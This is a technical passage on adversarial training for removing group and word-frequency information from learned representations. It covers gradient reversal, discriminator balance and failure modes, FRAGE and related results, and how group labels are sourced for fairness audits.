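A discriminator can miss information because it is too small or because it is stale, meaning that the encoder has changed since the discriminator last fitted it. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) notes that its adversarial estimate reaches the true bound only as the adversary approaches a global optimum. *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018) describes a case of staleness in a network that judges physical stability. After 120 epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training,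 the researchers froze the main network and continued to train the discriminator. Its performance rose back to that of a discriminator trained with no adversarial pressure on the network, because the encoder had kept shifting the information without removing it. The main task had still improved, which suggests that the shifting also made the information harder for the task's output layers to use.

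### One gradient step by hand

In a simple example, the representation is a single number, $h = 0.5$. The task head multiplies it by a weight $w = 1$, and the discriminator multiplies it by $u = 2$. Each applies the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ to get the probability of label 1. The correct label is 1 for both. The gradient of the task loss with respect to $h$ is $w(\sigma(wh) - 1)$, and the gradient of the discriminator loss is the same with $u$ in place of $w$.

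| | Probability of the correct label | Gradient on $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task head | σ(0.5) = 0.622 | 1 × (0.622 − 1) = −0.378 |
| Discriminator | σ(1.0) = 0.731 | 2 × (0.731 − 1) = −0.538 |

Both gradients are negative, so a larger $h$ would lower both losses. Training on the task alone would therefore make the group easier to detect. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* warns that unless the objective explicitly works against the adversary, the model will probably end up helping it.

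The encoder's total gradient is −0.378 + 0.538λ, which changes sign at λ = 0.70. At λ = 0.5 the gradient is −0.109, and since a training step moves against the gradient, $h$ still rises, but more slowly than it would for the task alone. At λ = 1 the gradient is +0.160 and $h$ falls. With a step size of 0.1, $h$ drops from 0.5 to 0.484, which raises the task loss from 0.474 to 0.480 and the discriminator's loss from 0.313 to 0.322.

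The discriminator's weight $u$ follows its gradient of −0.134 without reversal, so it rises from 2 to about 2.013. If a programmer forgot the minus sign on the encoder's side, the encoder's total gradient at λ = 1 would be about −0.92, and the encoder would make the groups easier to tell apart.

In a real model, $h$ has hundreds of dimensions, and the two gradients rarely lie along the same line. The encoder can therefore often lower the task loss and raise the discriminator's loss in the same step, which it can't do here.

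The value of λ at which the update changes direction also depends on the discriminator's confidence. The next table varies only $u$.

| Discriminator weight $u$ | Probability of the correct group | Gradient on $h$ | λ at which the update changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.562 | −0.219 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.731 | −0.538 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.993 | −0.067 | 5.64 |

Edwards and Storkey call keeping the adversary and encoder in balance the key issue in training. The encoder gets a weak gradient if the adversary is too good and an uninformative one if it is too poor. A fixed λ can therefore be too strong at one point in training and too weak at another.

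### Two training loops

With gradient reversal, all the parameters move in one pass:

```
reverse(h, lam):
    forward:   return h
    backward:  return -lam * incoming gradient

for each batch (x, y, g):
    h = encoder(x)
    task_loss = cross_entropy(task_head(h), y)
    disc_loss = cross_entropy(discriminator(reverse(h, lam)), g)
    take one step on all parameters to lower task_loss + disc_loss
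```

The last line has a plus sign because the layer already supplies the minus sign. Ganin and Lempitsky write it this way. The later paper by Ganin and colleagues prints a minus sign there, which looks like a mistake because the update rules just before it are correct. Code that followed the printed formula literally would train the discriminator to increase its own loss and the encoder to reduce that loss.

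It is also better to put λ inside the reversal layer than in front of `disc_loss`, where it would also scale the discriminator's updates and, at λ = 0, stop it from learning.

The alternative is to update the two sides in alternation:

```
repeat:
    k times:
        draw a batch (x, y, g)
        h = encoder(x), with the encoder held fixed
        update the discriminator to lower disc_loss
    draw a batch (x, y, g)
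    h = encoder(x)
    update the encoder and task head to lower
        task_loss - lam * disc_loss, with the discriminator held fixed
```

Edwards and Storkey used strict alternation (k = 1) by default. Their printed pseudocode swaps the two sets of parameters in its update lines. They also tried skipping the discriminator's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's update when the discriminator's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes improved results, but they did not investigate it further.

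Gradient reversal is simpler and takes less computation, and recent work still uses it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to RoBERTa and describes it as maximising over φ implicitly, without alternation. This slightly overstates what reversal does, because a single gradient step is far from a maximum. Alternation with a larger k keeps the discriminator closer to its optimum but takes more computation. Engineers can get some of the same effect with reversal by giving the discriminator its own optimiser and a higher learning rate. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) sets that rate at five times the encoder's.

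### Choosing λ and the size of the discriminator

A newly initialised discriminator gives the encoder a noisy gradient, so it makes sense to start with a small λ. Ganin and colleagues used the schedule

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

where $p$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. λ is 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 by halfway. The schedule applied only to the encoder, while the discriminator trained at full weight throughout. They did not tune the constant 10, so nobody should read much into it.

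Published values of λ vary widely. Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, trained one model on 16 sets of reviews, with a discriminator that predicted which set a text came from. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, worked with tabular records and hid attributes such as race and gender.

| Study | Discriminator | λ |
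|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | 0.001 |
| Liu and colleagues | A single linear layer | 0.05 |
| Ganin and colleagues, image models | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or one of 100 for handwritten digits | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Raff and Sylvester | Two layers of 40 units | 100 |

These λ values are not comparable. How strongly the adversarial term affects the encoder depends on λ multiplied by the discriminator's gradient. That gradient varies with the discriminator's weights, as the example above shows, and with whether the code sums or averages its losses. A value from one paper is at best a starting point for a search on another model, and that search also has to measure what a new attacker can recover. Liu and colleagues chose λ by task performance, which suited their aim of better classification but would not select for removal.

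Ganin and colleagues say that the discriminator should be large enough to represent every function that the task head can. Otherwise the task head could use group information that the discriminator cannot detect. A linear discriminator paired with a two-layer task head fails this condition. A larger discriminator gets closer to the best possible loss, but it can also memorise the training examples, which makes its training loss a poor measure of what the representation contains. The image segmentation study used hidden layers of 256 and 128 units with dropout, which makes memorising harder by switching off random units during training.

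### How training fails

If λ is too large, task accuracy can stay at chance, or at the share of the most common label. This is the collapse described earlier, in which every input gets the same vector or, as Zhao and colleagues add, random noise. The signs are a discriminator loss at $H(G)$, a task loss no better than that of always predicting the label proportions, and nearly identical vectors for different inputs. Lowering λ or raising it more gradually usually makes sense. Neither change will help if the task label and the group coincide, because then no representation can encode one without the other.

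This failure can produce results that look like success. On census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, Raff and Sylvester report 75.4% accuracy, a gap between groups of 0.0000 and a consistency score of 1.0000, meaning that similar people always received the same prediction. A model that gave everyone the same answer would produce these figures, since about three-quarters of the people in the data earn less than that. They chose the epoch with the smallest gap and used accuracy only to break ties, which would favour such a model. They also found that any λ from 50 to 2,000 worked equally well, as one would expect if the adversarial term had already overwhelmed the task. None of this proves a collapse, but it is a good reason to check the spread of predictions before treating a gap of zero as a success.

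Training can also oscillate. The encoder moves one group's vectors to the region that the discriminator associates with the other group, the discriminator fits the new arrangement, and the encoder moves them again. The discriminator's accuracy swings above and below chance, though a new classifier could recover the group at any point. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, examined a model small enough to plot, with one weight each for the encoder, task head and discriminator. With the task weight held at zero, the other two weights moved around the equilibrium without approaching it. Training did converge with a different form of discriminator, so oscillation is not inevitable. More discriminator updates per encoder update, or a lower encoder learning rate, should reduce it.

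A discriminator can end up well below chance while the representation still contains all the group information, though the low accuracy is easy to mistake for very thorough removal. In the earlier example, a perfect reader could be 90% sure of each person's group. If the discriminator gives that 90% to the wrong group each time, its accuracy is 10% and its loss is 2.08, three times the loss of guessing. Reversing its answers would give 90% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues define an attacker's advantage so that always being wrong counts as much as always being right.

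The best possible discriminator never has a loss above $H(G)$, because it can always predict the group proportions. A training loss that stays above $H(G)$ therefore indicates that the discriminator is stale or that its training is broken. Broken training can arise, according to Raff and Sylvester, if the loss penalises the whole network, discriminator included, for predicting the attribute correctly. The network could then learn to predict the attribute very well and invert the answer in its last layers. To prevent this, updates to the discriminator's own parameters must always aim to make it more accurate. The target for its accuracy is chance, and even a result at chance needs to be confirmed with an attacker.

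Single examples can destabilise training too. With $u = 10$ in the worked example, the gradient on $h$ was −0.067 for a person from the expected group, but it would be +9.93, about 150 times the size, for a person from the other group with the same $h$. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes this problem with outliers and the usual remedy, capping the size of the discriminator's gradient.

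### Asking for uniform predictions

Gradient reversal keeps pushing after the discriminator has reached chance. Suppose the encoder has moved $h$ from 0.5 to −0.5, with $u$ still at 2. The discriminator now gives the correct group a probability of 0.269, and its gradient has grown in magnitude to −1.46, so reversal pushes $h$ down even harder than before.

Roy and Boddeti propose a different loss for the encoder. The discriminator still trains on the correct labels, but the encoder minimises the divergence between the discriminator's predictions and the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every group the same probability:

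$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(D_\phi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,U\big)$$

In the worked example, the gradient of the new term on $h$ is +0.393 at $h = 0.5$ and −0.393 at $h = -0.5$. Gradient descent therefore moves $h$ towards zero from either side, and at zero the discriminator gives each group a probability of 50%. The new term doesn't reward inversion, although the encoder can still retain information that a weak or stale discriminator fails to detect.

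The losses also differ when there are more than two groups. Suppose the discriminator assigns three groups probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 for one person and 0.33 each for another, and the first group is correct for both. The ordinary loss is the same for both people because it depends only on the probability of the correct group. But the uneven prediction contains more information, since it suggests that the second group is unlikely. The uniform loss penalises only the uneven prediction.

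The uniform loss converged in the three-weight model, but the ordinary loss did not. On artificial data, an attacker trained afterwards reached 63% accuracy against the uniform loss and 70% against the ordinary one. On photographs of faces, where the hidden attribute was one of five lighting directions, the attacker reached 40% and 57%, and the person's identity was recognised equally well under both losses. Both attacker accuracies on faces are far above the 20% expected from guessing. These experiments used small networks on images and synthetic points, so they are only suggestive for language models.

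If the discriminator were always optimal, the two losses would differ only by a constant, because both would then depend on $H(G \mid Z)$ alone. The advantage of the uniform loss comes from how it behaves when the discriminator is not optimal. Its drawback appears when groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, a discriminator with no information should predict 90% and 10%, but the uniform loss trains the encoder towards a 50% and 50% prediction that an accurate discriminator will never output. The group proportions would be a more sensible target.

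The encoder's part of this loss needs no group labels, which could help with names whose group is uncertain. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) still uses the idea. It splits the representation into parts and, where a part should not reveal an attribute, pushes predictions of that attribute towards a uniform distribution.

Ganin and Lempitsky tried a simpler variation, in which the encoder minimises the discriminator's loss on swapped labels. This gives a stronger gradient when the discriminator is very confident (a magnitude of 9.93 instead of 0.067 at $u = 10$), but they saw no significant improvement. Swapping the labels also rewards inversion, as gradient reversal does.

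### Hiding several attributes

With $K$ attributes, each has its own discriminator and its own weight:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\max_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K}\; L_{\text{task}} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_{\text{disc},k}$$

Li and colleagues wrote the objective in this form for text. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) used a single λ for age, gender and ethnicity in hospital data. This is simpler, but it can't give more weight to the attribute that is hardest to hide.

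Hiding one attribute can make another disparity worse. Raff and Sylvester trained a classifier on hospital records and measured how much its average predictions differed between groups, in percentage points.

| Attribute hidden | Racial gap | Gender gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.6 | 62.9% |
| Race | 0.2 | 7.1 | 58.4% |
| Gender | 7.9 | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 59.8% |

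Their explanation is that when a model loses one useful signal, it relies more on others that correlate with the task. However, in a second version of the model, which learned to reconstruct its inputs, hiding race slightly reduced the gender gap. An encoder trained to hide the frequency of names might similarly come to depend more on their spelling or number of tokens.

Li and colleagues found that hiding one attribute of a review's writer usually made the others harder to recover as well. Without any adversary, a discriminator identified the writer's location, out of five, 53.4% of the time. Hiding age alone reduced this to 41.0%, and hiding location alone reduced it to 22.1%. Hiding age, gender and location together gave 28.1%, so the extra discriminators apparently cost some protection for location. (These figures come from the discriminators that took part in training, and new attackers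 might do better.)

Separate discriminators for race and gender can also miss information about combinations of the two. For example, if all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, a representation could reveal only whether a person is in the group made up of White men and Black women, without revealing race or gender alone. Both discriminators would stay at chance, yet a classifier could use the representation to treat Black women differently from Black men. A single discriminator with one class for each combination would detect this. It requires only a small code change, since cross-entropy works for any number of classes, but it has fewer examples of each class to learn from.

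## Using word frequency as the discriminator's label

Word frequency is the easiest discriminator label to obtain, because engineers can count words without knowing anyone's race or gender. Adversarial training with this label has improved models' performance on their tasks, but any benefit to social groups is so far an inference.

### FRAGE

Gong and colleagues built FRAGE because the embeddings of rare words had poor neighbours. In one set of embeddings, the words nearest to "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. The word "accept" was only the 30,612th nearest to "accepts". More than 90% of the neighbours of rare words were also rare.

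They sorted the vocabulary by count and labelled the top 20% of words popular and the rest rare. The cutoff was roughly one occurrence per million words in their translation data and one per ten million in their news data. The discriminator took a single word's embedding from the embedding table, without any surrounding text, and predicted $f(w)$, the probability that word $w$ is rare. It was a logistic regression for language modelling and translation, and a network with one hidden layer for the other tasks. The adversarial weight λ was 0.1 throughout. Training alternated single updates of the model and the discriminator, as in the earlier loop with k = 1, but the discriminator's batch consisted of vocabulary words instead of text (in most of the tasks, the whole vocabulary).

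The printed formula for the discriminator's loss is easy to misread:

$$L_D = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{pop}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{pop}}} \log f(w) + \frac{1}{|V_{\text{rare}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{rare}}} \log\big(1 - f(w)\big)$$

Most readers will assume that $f$ is the probability of the class in the first sum, the popular words. On that reading, lowering $L_D$ would make the discriminator worse. But $f$ is the probability of "rare", so each term is the log-probability of the wrong label, and lowering it does train the discriminator in the right direction. The trouble is that it can fall forever. If the discriminator gives a popular word a 10% chance of being rare, the term is −2.30, and at 1% it is −4.61. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same aim and stops at zero:

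$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\frac{1}{|V_{\text{pop}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{pop}}} \log\big(1 - f(w)\big) - \frac{1}{|V_{\text{rare}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{rare}}} \log f(w)$$

The same two cases now score 0.105 and 0.010. The loss averages each class separately, so the rare words don't dominate just because there are four times as many of them. A discriminator with no information does best by predicting 50% for every word, which gives a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.386.

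The table shows some of the 2018 results. The similarity scores are rank correlations with human judgements, multiplied by 100. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.

| Test | Baseline | With FRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, rare words | 52.67 | 58.12 |
| Word similarity, RG65 word pairs | 75.63 | 78.78 |
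| WikiText-2 perplexity, AWD-LSTM (a recurrent language model) | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Penn Treebank perplexity, AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| WMT14 English-German BLEU, base Transformer | 27.30 | 28.36 |
| WMT14 English-German BLEU, big Transformer | 28.40 | 29.11 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | 92.41% | 93.07% |

All ten datasets showed a gain, but some gains are small enough for noise to matter. A conference reviewer of the paper by Gong and colleagues complained that it had no significance tests. The notes to *Frequency-Agnostic*, their released code, give some idea of the noise. Under a newer version of PyTorch, a stronger language model reached a perplexity of 53.82 on Penn Treebank, where the paper had reported 53.31 against a baseline of 54.44. If the baseline did not change, the new software removed nearly half the gain. AWD-LSTM did slightly better than in the paper. The WikiText-2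 command in those notes uses λ = 0.02 and a cut at 8,000 words, about 24% of the vocabulary, so anyone reproducing the work should check which settings they have.

### Why removing frequency could help the task

More than half of the rare words in the study were nouns, such as company and city names, and over 30% were other grammatical forms of popular words. A model's later layers are trained mostly on popular words. If "accepts" lies in the same region as "accept", those layers can presumably process it similarly, but if rare words occupy a separate region, what the model learned about "accept" may not carry over to "accepts".

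But the discriminator can only make the embeddings of rare words overlap with those of popular words as a group. As another reviewer pointed out, a rare word could land among popular words and still be far from its own synonyms. The task loss has to move "accepts" close to "accept" specifically. This is plausibly easier once the two groups overlap, but the paper doesn't test that or check whether the better translations used more rare words.

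Gong and colleagues tried two other remedies for word rarity, and neither produced the same gain. Dividing each word's loss by its frequency lowered BLEU on WMT14 below the baseline, to 26.04. Under that rule, a word 1,000 times rarer than another gets 1,000 times the weight, so a few rare words can dominate a training step. Shrinking the embeddings with weight decay, a standard regulariser, gave 26.76.

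Later evidence conflicts with their account of the geometry, in which rare words stay near the origin, where training starts them, while frequent words move away. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, and finds that the embeddings of frequent tokens settle early while those of rare tokens spread more widely. This doesn't affect the method, because a discriminator can learn whichever difference exists.

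A discriminator on the embedding table can't remove all frequency information, however large λ is. Each word has one vector and one label, so as long as no two words share a vector, an attacker that memorised the table could look up the label. FRAGE can remove only patterns that hold across many words, such as a direction along which frequency increases. Its evidence of removal is plots of the embeddings in which rare and popular words look better mixed. It doesn't include results from an attacker trained to predict the labels.

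### A discriminator on contextual states

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Frequency-induced Adversarial Tuning and Incomplete Sentence Filtering*, moved the discriminator from the embedding table to the output of a pretrained BERT. They did this to improve sentence embeddings, which they computed by averaging the token vectors.

They counted BERT's tokens in BookCorpus and labelled the less frequent half of the vocabulary rare. (BookCorpus is only part of BERT's training text.) The discriminator has two linear layers and predicts the label of every token in every sentence. The full objective, with its signs corrected, is

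$$\min_{\text{encoder},\,\text{classifier}}\;\max_{\text{discriminator}}\; R + \beta L_{\text{missing}} - \alpha L_{\text{disc}}$$

$R$ is a contrastive loss, which pulls two altered copies of a sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. The published formula has a plus sign before the discriminator's cross-entropy, which would train the encoder to help the discriminator. This is probably a typo, since the training used gradient reversal. Both weights were 1, and training began with a short warm-up on $R$ alone.

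The remaining term, $L_{\text{missing}}$, is not adversarial. The researchers masked 20% of the rare words in a copy of each sentence and trained a classifier, together with the encoder, to tell the copy from the original. This makes rare words count for more in the sentence's vector. The encoder therefore learns to hide a word's rarity from the discriminator while making the word's absence detectable by the classifier. Giving rare words more weight may be sensible for sentence similarity, but on a résumé it could give a rare name more influence.

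The next table again shows rank correlations with human judgements, averaged over seven sets of sentence pairs. ConSERT and SimCSE are the two contrastive methods that supplied $R$.

| Training | ConSERT | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 71.98 | 74.60 |
| With the frequency discriminator | 72.80 | 75.66 |
| With the missing-word classifier | 72.48 | 75.36 |
| With both | 73.29 | 76.18 |

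The discriminator alone added 0.82 and 1.06 points, slightly more than the other classifier did. On one of the seven sets, however, it lowered ConSERT's score from 65.28 to 63.67. Sentence similarity was the only task tested, and the evidence that frequency information was removed is again visual.

Their loss also averages over running text, while FRAGE's averages over the vocabulary. If word counts follow Zipf's law and are inversely proportional to rank, the rarer half of a 30,000-token vocabulary makes up only about 6% of the text. A discriminator could be right 94% of the time by labeling every token common, and rare tokens would contribute little to the loss. Averaging each class separately, as FRAGE does, would fix this.

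### Few successors

No papers from 2025 or 2026 seem to train a discriminator against word frequency in a language model, though word frequency still affects these models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rewrites test sentences with rarer words, and every base model gave the sentences steadily lower likelihoods as the words became rarer. Researchers have mostly turned to other ways of dealing with this problem.

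One alternative to a discriminator is to change the updates that rare tokens get. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits the gradient on a rare token's output embedding into a pull towards contexts where the token is the right answer and pushes away from all other contexts. The pushes from contexts where a common word was right damaged the embeddings most. Scaling them down cut perplexity on rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39, with total perplexity unchanged at 15.51. In the paper's plots, rare and common tokens no longer occupied separate regions, even though the method uses no discriminator. On the WMT14 task, the base model reached a BLEU of 28.70, slightly above FRAGE's 28.36 from the same published baseline.

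Other methods compensate for how little training rare tokens get. *TIDE* (2026) gives the example of a token that makes up about one in 120 million. With 16,384 tokens per batch, it appears in about one batch in 7,400, while a very common token appears in nearly all of them. *TIDE* adds memory blocks that supply information about the token. *Leviathan* (2026) replaces the embedding table with a function that all tokens share, so that a rare token benefits from updates to its neighbours. In a model with 400 million parameters, this halved perplexity on tokens seen fewer than ten times, but the gain disappeared for tokens seen more than about 100,000 times. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026) returns to reweighting in a milder form, for recommendation systems built like T5. It gives rarer tokens more weight under a rule in which each further occurrence of a token adds less information than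 the one before.

Frequency information can also be filtered out of a finished model, and *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that doing so improves text embeddings. None of these methods requires keeping a second network in balance with the first, which may be why so few people have gone back to using a discriminator.

### Where to draw the line between rare and common

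Little evidence supports the published thresholds. Gong and colleagues saw similar patterns with thresholds of 10%, 20% and 25%, but they tested these on ordinary embeddings, before any adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained with different thresholds, labelling from 10% to 90% of the vocabulary as rare, and got good scores from 30% and the best at 50%. They chose the threshold by its sentence similarity scores, so a different value might be best for hiding frequency or group information.

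A binary label can miss important differences in frequency between names. Wikipedia and BookCorpus together hold roughly three billion words, so the 6,292 occurrences of "Jamal" mentioned earlier come to about two per million, and those of "James" to about 160 per million. If the cutoff is one per million, both names are labeled popular, and the label does not capture the 78-fold gap between them. If the cutoff is ten per million, the names get opposite labels, and "Jamal" gets the same label as a word that occurs once.

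Subword tokenisers add a further problem, because the counts are for tokens rather than whole names. A rare name such as "Emilee" may contain a piece, such as "lee", that is common in other words. To hide how rare a name is, it makes more sense to count whole names and give the discriminator the average of the hidden states over the name's tokens.

A token's label can also change during training. Yu and colleagues labeled a token rare if it had seldom appeared in the most recent epoch's worth of batches. Updating the labels this way gave a total perplexity of 15.51, only slightly better than the 15.55 they got when they fixed the labels after the first epoch.

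A graded label would keep more of the information. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), which studies how embeddings shift when a word changes, takes the logarithm of one plus the count and divides the result into ten equal-sized bins. A discriminator could predict the bin with ordinary cross-entropy, but that loss treats a guess one bin away as no better than a guess nine bins away. Predicting the logarithm itself avoids this. With $n_w$ as the count of word $w$, $h_w$ as its vector and $d$ as the discriminator's prediction,

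$$L_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\big(\log(1+n_w) - d(h_w)\big)^2$$

A discriminator with no information about frequency minimizes its loss by always predicting the mean log count, and that loss equals the variance of the log counts. The encoder is trained to raise the discriminator's loss to this value, just as it is trained to raise it to $H(G)$ with class labels.

Nobody appears to have tried this against word frequency, and Yu and colleagues left more than two levels of rarity to future work. The closest work is in recommendation systems, where Xu, Shivaswamy and Zhang (2024), in *POSIT*, give their adversary a continuous score for how disadvantaged each film or product is, with no preset line between popular and unpopular. But that adversary raises the weight of disadvantaged items in the training loss rather than hiding which items they are.

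### What a language model needs frequency for

A model that generates text has to give "the" a higher probability than "thee", so it has to retain some information about frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this information in several models to a few dimensions of the last layer. These dimensions have extreme values on most inputs, and in most of the models tested they raise the scores of frequent tokens. Setting 36 of the 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B to zero cut its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict a wider range of tokens. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. Two of the eight models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, so not every model depends on such dimensions.

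Those dimensions concern the frequency of the next token, whereas a FRAGE discriminator predicts the frequency of the token whose embedding it receives. The two conflict when a model uses one embedding table for input and output, because the output scores depend on the same frequency patterns that adversarial training is meant to reduce. One of FRAGE's reviewers raised this side effect in 2018. The perplexity gains suggest that it did no harm overall at λ = 0.1, but that is a small weight, and a model with a separate bias for each output word could have stored frequency there. The conflict mostly goes away in a model that only classifies text.

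Some of the frequency information may also be useful for classification. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) gives some idea of how much removing it could hurt performance, though with a different method. It measures how much better a model is at choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair when that sentence has the more frequent words. Among standard models trained on a 10-million-word dataset, including T5-base, the gap was as large as 13.7 points. To shrink this gap, the method shares part of a token's learning signal with tokens of similar grammatical function at each training step.

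| Smoothing | Frequency gap | Grammar accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Low | 2.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| Medium | −0.2 | 72.1 | 67.2 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Removing about 70% of the gap did not lower the MNLI score, but removing the rest lowered it by about 2.5 points. The drop fits the evidence that models use word frequency as a cue in this kind of task. These models were small, and a discriminator may behave differently, but the result is a reason to try partial removal first.

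### What this would do for groups

Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 80% of group A have common names, compared with 30% of group B. An attacker that uses only whether a name is common predicts A for common names and B for rare ones. It correctly classifies 80% of A and 70% of B, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Perfectly removing frequency information reduces its accuracy to 50%.

But names differ in more than frequency. Suppose a name's spelling also correctly indicates the group for 65% of the people in each group, independently of whether the name is common within that group.

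| What the attacker can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 75% |
| Frequency and spelling | 75% |
| Spelling, once the frequency signal is gone | 65% |
| Neither | 50% |

Adding spelling to frequency doesn't raise the attacker's accuracy, because spelling is never strong enough evidence to change its guess. For example, among people with common names and B-like spellings, those from A still outnumber those from B by 28 to 19.5. The spelling signal could therefore be undetectable from an attacker's accuracy on the original model. Engineers who expected leakage to fall from 25 points to zero would find 15 points left.

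Training against a very good discriminator would also remove some of the spelling signal. Spelling is correlated with group, and group with frequency, so spelling alone distinguishes common from rare names with about 58% balanced accuracy. This is a weak signal to train against, and at λ = 0.1 the task loss could easily outweigh it if spelling is at all useful to the task.

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared results across social groups. They evaluated word similarity, prediction, translation, topic, sentiment and sentence similarity. Both studies show that training against frequency can accompany modest gains on such tasks, and that rare and common words look more mixed afterwards. The idea that this training reduces leakage of race or gender is an inference from the link between names and frequency, and the idea that it reduces disparities in decisions is a further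 inference from that. A rare name could also end up among common words unrelated to names, which would make its vector less informative about frequency without improving how the model treats people with that name.

The paper on syntactic smoothing comes closest to addressing the question. Its ethics statement cites Wolfe and Caliskan on rare names and suggests that the method might remove some of the resulting bias. The experiments did not study this directly, and the statement calls it a remaining risk.

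## Using group membership as the discriminator's label and auditing what remains

When names matched on frequency still show group differences, engineers can train the discriminator to predict the group itself. This requires group labels for at least some of the training texts and a separate audit afterwards.

### Where the labels come from

The best group labels are self-reported. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), whose discriminator also takes the task label as input, describes a policy of using only self-reported labels. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) has the same policy but notes that these labels are normally unavailable.

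Most studies therefore infer the group from something else. An and Rudinger took first names from US voter files, dropped any name with fewer than 200 entries, and gave a name a racial label if more than half of its bearers identified with that group. If 60% of a name's bearers are Black, its label is wrong for the other 40%. The 200-entry cutoff is also a problem because it removes the rarest names, for which frequency should matter most. Hospital records have a field for race, but Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* that it is an administrative category and often incomplete or wrong.

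Wrong labels distort the audit as well as the training. Suppose two groups are equal in size and a share $e$ of the labels in each is wrong at random. Then

$$\text{measured leakage} = (1-2e) \times \text{true leakage}$$

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a true leakage of 10 points is measured as 6. Errors that depend on the text can make leakage look larger than it is, as when race labels are guessed partly from an author's wording.

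Engineers may not need many group labels. In *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained the task head on all the texts and the discriminator only on those with a group label. With 100,000 training tweets, keeping 10% of the race labels gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity as keeping all of them. Keeping 1% still narrowed the gap between groups but reduced accuracy more. Using race labels from a different set of tweets worked less well than keeping 1% of the original labels.

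In another test, on hate speech, 0.1% of the age labels worked nearly as well as the full set. That is only about 31 tweets. It's hard to believe that a discriminator learned much about age from 31 tweets, so some of the improvement may have come from the noise that the discriminator added to training. (They measured gaps in decisions and did not run an attacker.)

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) also found that small labelled sets can be enough, and that a discriminator works much better with equal numbers from each group than with a random sample. So collecting a few thousand reliable labels is probably better than guessing a label for everyone.

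Where group labels don't exist, *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses people's free-text descriptions of themselves instead. It cites earlier work that used embeddings of people's names. Using name embeddings is slightly circular here, because they encode frequency as well as group membership.

### Predicting group and frequency together

The objective that Li and colleagues used for several personal attributes also works for group and frequency together:

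$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_g L_{\text{group}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{freq}}$$

Even with a perfect group discriminator, the frequency term can still be needed, because the discriminator would remove frequency information only where it reveals the group. Suppose a representation records only whether a name is in the rarer half of its own group's names. Half of each group qualifies, so the group can't be inferred from the representation, and the discriminator stays at chance. A résumé screener could still use the representation to mark down people with rarer names in both groups.

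The frequency label also covers names that have no group label. But using it removes frequency information the task may need, which is a reason to set $\lambda_f$ lower than $\lambda_g$. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### What Elazar and Goldberg found

The best-known evidence on group discriminators for text comes from Elazar and Goldberg, who used tweets because they could find no public hiring or credit data with the labels they needed. They built two simple tasks. For sentiment, they deleted the emojis from tweets that had clearly happy or sad ones and trained a model to predict which kind each tweet had contained. For mentions, they deleted the names of other users and trained the model to predict whether each tweet had contained any.

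The race labels were estimates from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with a confidence above 80%. The gender and age labels covered just 436 people. Annotators looked up their LinkedIn profiles, judged gender from names and photographs, and worked out age from a birth date or the year a degree began.

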